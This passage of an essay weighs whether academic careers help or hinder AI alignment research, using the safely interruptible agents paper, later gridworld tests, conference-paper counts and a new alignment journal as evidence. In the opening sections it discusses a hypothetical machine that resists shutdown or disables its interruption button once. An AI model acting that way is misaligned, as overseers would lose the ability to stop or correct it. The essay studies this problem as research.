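His complaint about caveats is wrong as stated. Orseau and Armstrong assume at the outset that the designers have already written a correct reward function, a very large assumption in alignment. They say their results for Q-learning and Sarsa need strong assumptions about the environment. In their conclusion, they ask whether the button could become reliable faster and admit that it is unclear whether every algorithm can be made safe in this way. They also say that interruptions planned in advance, such as a nightly shutdown, "may require a completely different solution".

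It would be fair to make the narrower complaint that Orseau and Armstrong don't discuss two problems that matter more for safety than the rate at which θₜ grows. They raise the worry that a superintelligent machine would resist shutdown, and they call their ideal agent a counter-example. But their proof concerns behaviour in the long run, and a dangerous machine might need to disable the button only once. A machine that assumes nobody will interrupt it again also has no reason to keep the button working if the button gets in its way.

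MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) provides some of the missing context. It explains that the work tries to formalise "one piece of the intuitive idea of corrigibility", and that another piece, making a machine indifferent to changes in its goals, needs separate work.

Stuart Armstrong partly agreed with Yudkowsky in the discussion. He called the mathematics "fun but ultimately pointless" and said that the paper hardly mentioned AI safety. But he had found writing it "immensely useful", because it taught him how to model such problems in terms that machine learning researchers like. He said he could now design similar methods for almost any kind of agent. He had also wanted researchers to accept a simple problem and a partial solution, so that he could later present harder versions by adding one assumption at a time.

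Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought it made sense for one paper to play down why it mattered, but he worried about a whole field doing so. If the best-known alignment papers all did this, newcomers might learn the wrong lessons before anyone got round to the harder versions. He suggested publishing a longer version of a paper alongside the official one, or explaining the result candidly in a blog post, as MIRI had done in this case.

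Later work gives Armstrong's strategy some support. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the idea into a small test in which a machine can press a button that disables interruptions, and a safely interruptible machine should ignore the button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the definition to several machines that learn together. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) corrected Orseau and Armstrong's suggestion that algorithms that learn about the policy they are following, such as Sarsa, respond differently to interruption from those that learn about another policy, such as Q-learning. One variant of Sarsa ends up behaving like Q-learning, so this distinction does not predict how an algorithm will respond.

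Other researchers could therefore test, extend and correct the result, which is modest methodological progress. The result is still far from applying to today's chatbots, which developers mostly train with policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes these methods as not safely interruptible without changes.

The paper is also an odd example of how academic careers affect research, because neither Laurent Orseau nor Armstrong had to publish it to win tenure. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind. Armstrong was at the Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers were unusually free to choose their topics, and was also affiliated with MIRI. They accepted a narrower version of the problem because they wanted machine learning researchers to read the paper, and anyone trying to persuade that audience from outside a university would face much the same choice.

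### Do academic careers reward the wrong problems?

Few people dispute that academic careers reward publication. Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* says that a "hyper-competitive academic job market" works against science's search for truth, and that a bad study that goes viral can still help its author win tenure. The claim that these incentives push researchers away from hard problems needs more support.

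Wei Dai, a cryptographer, offered Yudkowsky several counterexamples: complexity theory, public-key cryptography, zero-knowledge proofs (which let someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true) and the foundations of decision theory. Another participant objected that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had invented public-key cryptography first. Dai replied that academics had reinvented it independently about four years later, with far fewer resources.

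These examples are evidence that universities can do deep conceptual work. They are weaker evidence about universities today, because they all date from the 1940s to the 1980s and Yudkowsky thinks academia has become much worse since then. Bensinger doubted that earlier researchers were so much better. If they had been, he would have expected at least one of them to think seriously about alignment in the 1950s or 1960s.

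Dai worried that academia might fail at alignment. He had begun by asking why it had not produced Bitcoin or some newer ideas in decision theory, and he wanted a theory that explained its successes as well as its failures. Armstrong answered that academic fields are often productive but narrow. An idea that falls between two fields may not interest researchers in either, because it doesn't solve a problem they are working on.

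Some evidence suggests that what is good for a scientist's career can narrow science as a whole. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI tools published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics studied shrank. The study was not about alignment, and scientists who were already productive may have adopted the tools sooner.

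In alignment, one can at least count what the big conferences accept. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) had a language model classify 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2026. It defines AI safety as work on misalignment and the risks of frontier AI, and puts fairness and factual reliability in separate classes. That left 2,328 safety papers, including these:

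| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (looking for ways to make a model misbehave) | 286 | 12% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 9 | 0.4% |

Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goals and decisions that Yudkowsky's institute championed, is almost absent, as we would expect if the critique were right. But control is even rarer, although researchers can test it in ordinary experiments on current models. A topic may be scarce at conferences because it is new or because its researchers publish elsewhere, and the count leaves out workshops, preprints and forum posts. A better test would be to follow proposals or drafts on each topic and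 record which ones researchers abandoned, and why.

Academics may also choose a topic for career reasons that have little to do with its importance. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper in which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joke about why academics take up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, expects something similar if a donor endows a professorship in AI safety. In a comment on the forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety*, he predicted the university would take the money, let its professors carry on as before and add "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. He had no such objection to funding a particular project led by someone like Stuart Russell, because a donor can judge that project on its merits and compare it with others outside academia.

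A project grant gives the funder more control than an endowed chair does. AISI assessed every application to its Alignment Project for relevance before it chose 60, though a skilled applicant can also relabel a project to make it seem relevant. The security of an endowed chair, which would let a professor ignore the donor's purpose, would also let her spend ten years on a problem that yields no papers, an advantage that Byrnes's warning doesn't account for. Comparing what professors published before and after they took up such chairs could test the warning, but there are probably too few of these chairs so far.

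### The same pull outside universities

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that most of the field has drifted towards easy problems, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. But he puts little of the blame on universities.

His explanation starts with two new researchers on short grants or a training programme such as MATS. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even when it could fool the sensors people use to check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees no way forward and moves to AI policy. Bob works on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying, without anyone having to decide that his problem matters more.

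Even modest differences of this kind can change which problems a field works on. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, half of those still working on hard problems and 90 per cent of those on easy ones produce enough results to continue. After three years, about six people are left on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones, even though nobody has changed their mind about which problems are important.

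Wentworth thinks people also flinch from hard problems before seriously trying them, and then find reasons why the easier work is useful. He adds that a chief executive who wants to race ahead will tend to adopt whichever expert's theory of alignment seems to permit it.

He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current one. He thinks nothing can replace years of technical study, so his plan would still rely on universities to train people, even if it then kept them away from academic careers.

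Funders could test part of this argument by checking their own records to see whether people who start on harder topics leave sooner. But they couldn't test the claim that Bob's work is useless, because nobody yet knows which problems must be solved to make AI safe. Wentworth assumes the claim is true, though he concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

One reader objected that the work behind today's AI had also looked shallow. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and the early research on how models improve with scale got little notice when it came out. Academic taste was a poor guide to what would work, and so were theories about which problems were deep. In the same exchange, Wentworth conceded that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

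MIRI's record weakens the case that academic incentives are mostly to blame. For two decades it had much of the freedom that Yudkowsky recommends, and it didn't solve alignment either. A researcher whom MIRI once supported, and who still values its work, wrote in reply to Wentworth that MIRI had been something of an echo chamber and had engaged too little with earlier research. One institute can't settle the question, since the problem may just be very hard. Resolution, the well-funded non-profit that former AISI staff helped to start, may offer a better comparison in a few years, though any difference in results could also come from its higher pay and larger computing budget.

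### Does publishing make the work more precise?

*The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that alignment researchers need more pressure to publish in academic venues. A paper has to present a definite solution to a definite problem, and its author then gets feedback from people who know the relevant methods. According to the post, academics will sometimes chase whatever is easiest to publish, but this is better than being unable to measure much progress at all.

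The interruptible agents paper supports this argument better than it supports Yudkowsky's. While the goal was just a machine that wouldn't mind interruptions, nobody could have said whether Sarsa met it. A formal definition made it possible to show that Sarsa fails and to find a repair, and it gave researchers in 2021 something exact enough to correct.

Defining a problem can also commit researchers to the wrong one. A reader of the post replied that nobody knows how to simplify alignment without losing what makes it hard, and that someone who managed it might already have done most of the work. Another said that academics would work on quick subproblems and what current systems allow, and neglect the central difficulties. He thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that people needed a solution in ten.

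The critique also assumes that the hardest questions need long theoretical work. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* argues instead that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and expects the same of alignment. If so, a system that rewards many short experiments could suit the problem fairly well, provided the experiments bear on alignment.

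One reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that Einstein worked on an idea for about ten years before he had a theory to publish. Another warned that people reason badly through long abstract arguments without evidence to correct them. Researchers won't know which point is the better guide until they have a method that works on very capable systems or have seen current methods fail.

### How much do other academics contribute?

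Yudkowsky was judging academics whom donors had paid to work on alignment. Many other academics work on related problems for their own reasons. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech estimated that their contribution was at least of the same order as that of the dedicated community, meaning groups and individuals motivated largely by the long-term risks. He counted university centres such as Berkeley's as part of that community, so his estimate of the academic contribution excludes them.

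Leech began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He estimated the relevant share of their work as

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research aimed at greater capability, and S is the share aimed at the safety of current systems. CS is the part of capability research that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety research that also helps in the long term. He then assumed that a unit of this academic work was worth 80 per cent less than a unit of work aimed directly at alignment.

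Suppose that C is 90 per cent, S is 5 per cent, CS is 5 per cent and SL is 10 per cent (illustrative figures, not Leech's). SR is then 0.95 per cent, or about 800 of the 84,000 academics. After the 80 per cent discount, their work is equivalent to that of 160 dedicated researchers. For comparison, one review of the field found about 110 researchers who had published relevant work in 2019.

The answer depends almost entirely on guesses. Vojta Kovařík commented that working on a relevant topic without having the long-term risks in mind might reduce the work's usefulness by only 10 per cent, or by as much as 98 per cent. The table uses his two figures as alternative discounts, and shows how many dedicated researchers the academics would be worth:

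| Short-term safety work that also helps in the long term (SL) | 10% discount | 80% discount (Leech) | 98% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 718 | 160 | 16 |
| 1% | 72 | 16 | 2 |

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, gave Leech a 30 per cent chance of being roughly right. He suspected that people who aren't trying to solve the core problems seldom help much with them, and estimated that the dedicated community had done about 70 per cent of the valuable work. With the illustrative figures above and 110 dedicated researchers, his estimate would imply a discount of about 94 per cent. Shlegeris also noticed a tension in Leech's evidence, because Leech listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, then named two he considered more significant that the dedicated community had made in about a year.

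Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, agreed with the central point but noted that most problems get indirect help from neighbouring fields. Leech's argument therefore makes alignment look less neglected than before, but not necessarily less neglected than other causes. Leech was a doctoral student at the time, which he disclosed as a conflict of interest. He later judged that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

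His examples are more convincing than his total. They include TAMER, the Texas system that learned from human scores, and inverse reinforcement learning, which Berkeley built its assistance games on. Another is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Orseau and Armstrong used the academic theory around it in their proof. The examples show that work not aimed at alignment can later become important to it, but a list of successes can't show how often that happens.

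More academics now work on these subjects deliberately. In the 2026 count of conference papers, the share on safety rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders on the project's list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search misses some links, so the true number is somewhat higher, but most of the growth came from papers without such links. *You should go to ML conferences* supports this with an earlier personal guess that the big conferences have two or three times as much relevant work on current kinds of AI as a reader would find by following LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar channels.

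None of this measures the value of the research. The 2026 count tried to avoid treating more papers as success, and it recommends that funders concentrate on making the research better and more relevant. It considered scoring each paper by how much it might reduce the most serious risks, but found that language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed. Shlegeris and Leech would need such a score to settle their argument.

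### A journal for the missing work

Researchers can also try to change how alignment work is reviewed. Early in 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced plans for a journal devoted mainly to the theory of alignment. *An alignment journal* argues that machine learning conferences serve such work badly, partly because they lack suitable reviewers, and that forums don't certify its quality. The founders decided to pay reviewers and to have them write a short guide, published with each paper, explaining whom the paper is for, what it adds and where it falls short.

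By autumn the journal had an editorial board and rules, set out in *The Alignment Journal*. Its senior editors include professors such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Ben Van Roy, and non-profit researchers such as Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet. A paper's main claim should matter beyond the particular model, dataset or benchmark used to test it. The editors decline benchmark papers without review, and they welcome negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea if the reason for the failure is clear. Authors must state serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract. This rule addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about the interruptible agents paper.

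The journal will partly test the critique. If conferences have been holding back good theoretical work, the editors should soon receive strong papers that could not be published elsewhere. If few arrive, the problems may be too hard, or too few people may be trained to work on them. It is too early to tell, because in the autumn the editors were still inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Academic careers will change more slowly, because an article in the journal will help a young researcher find a post only if hiring committees give it weight, which the editors cannot control.
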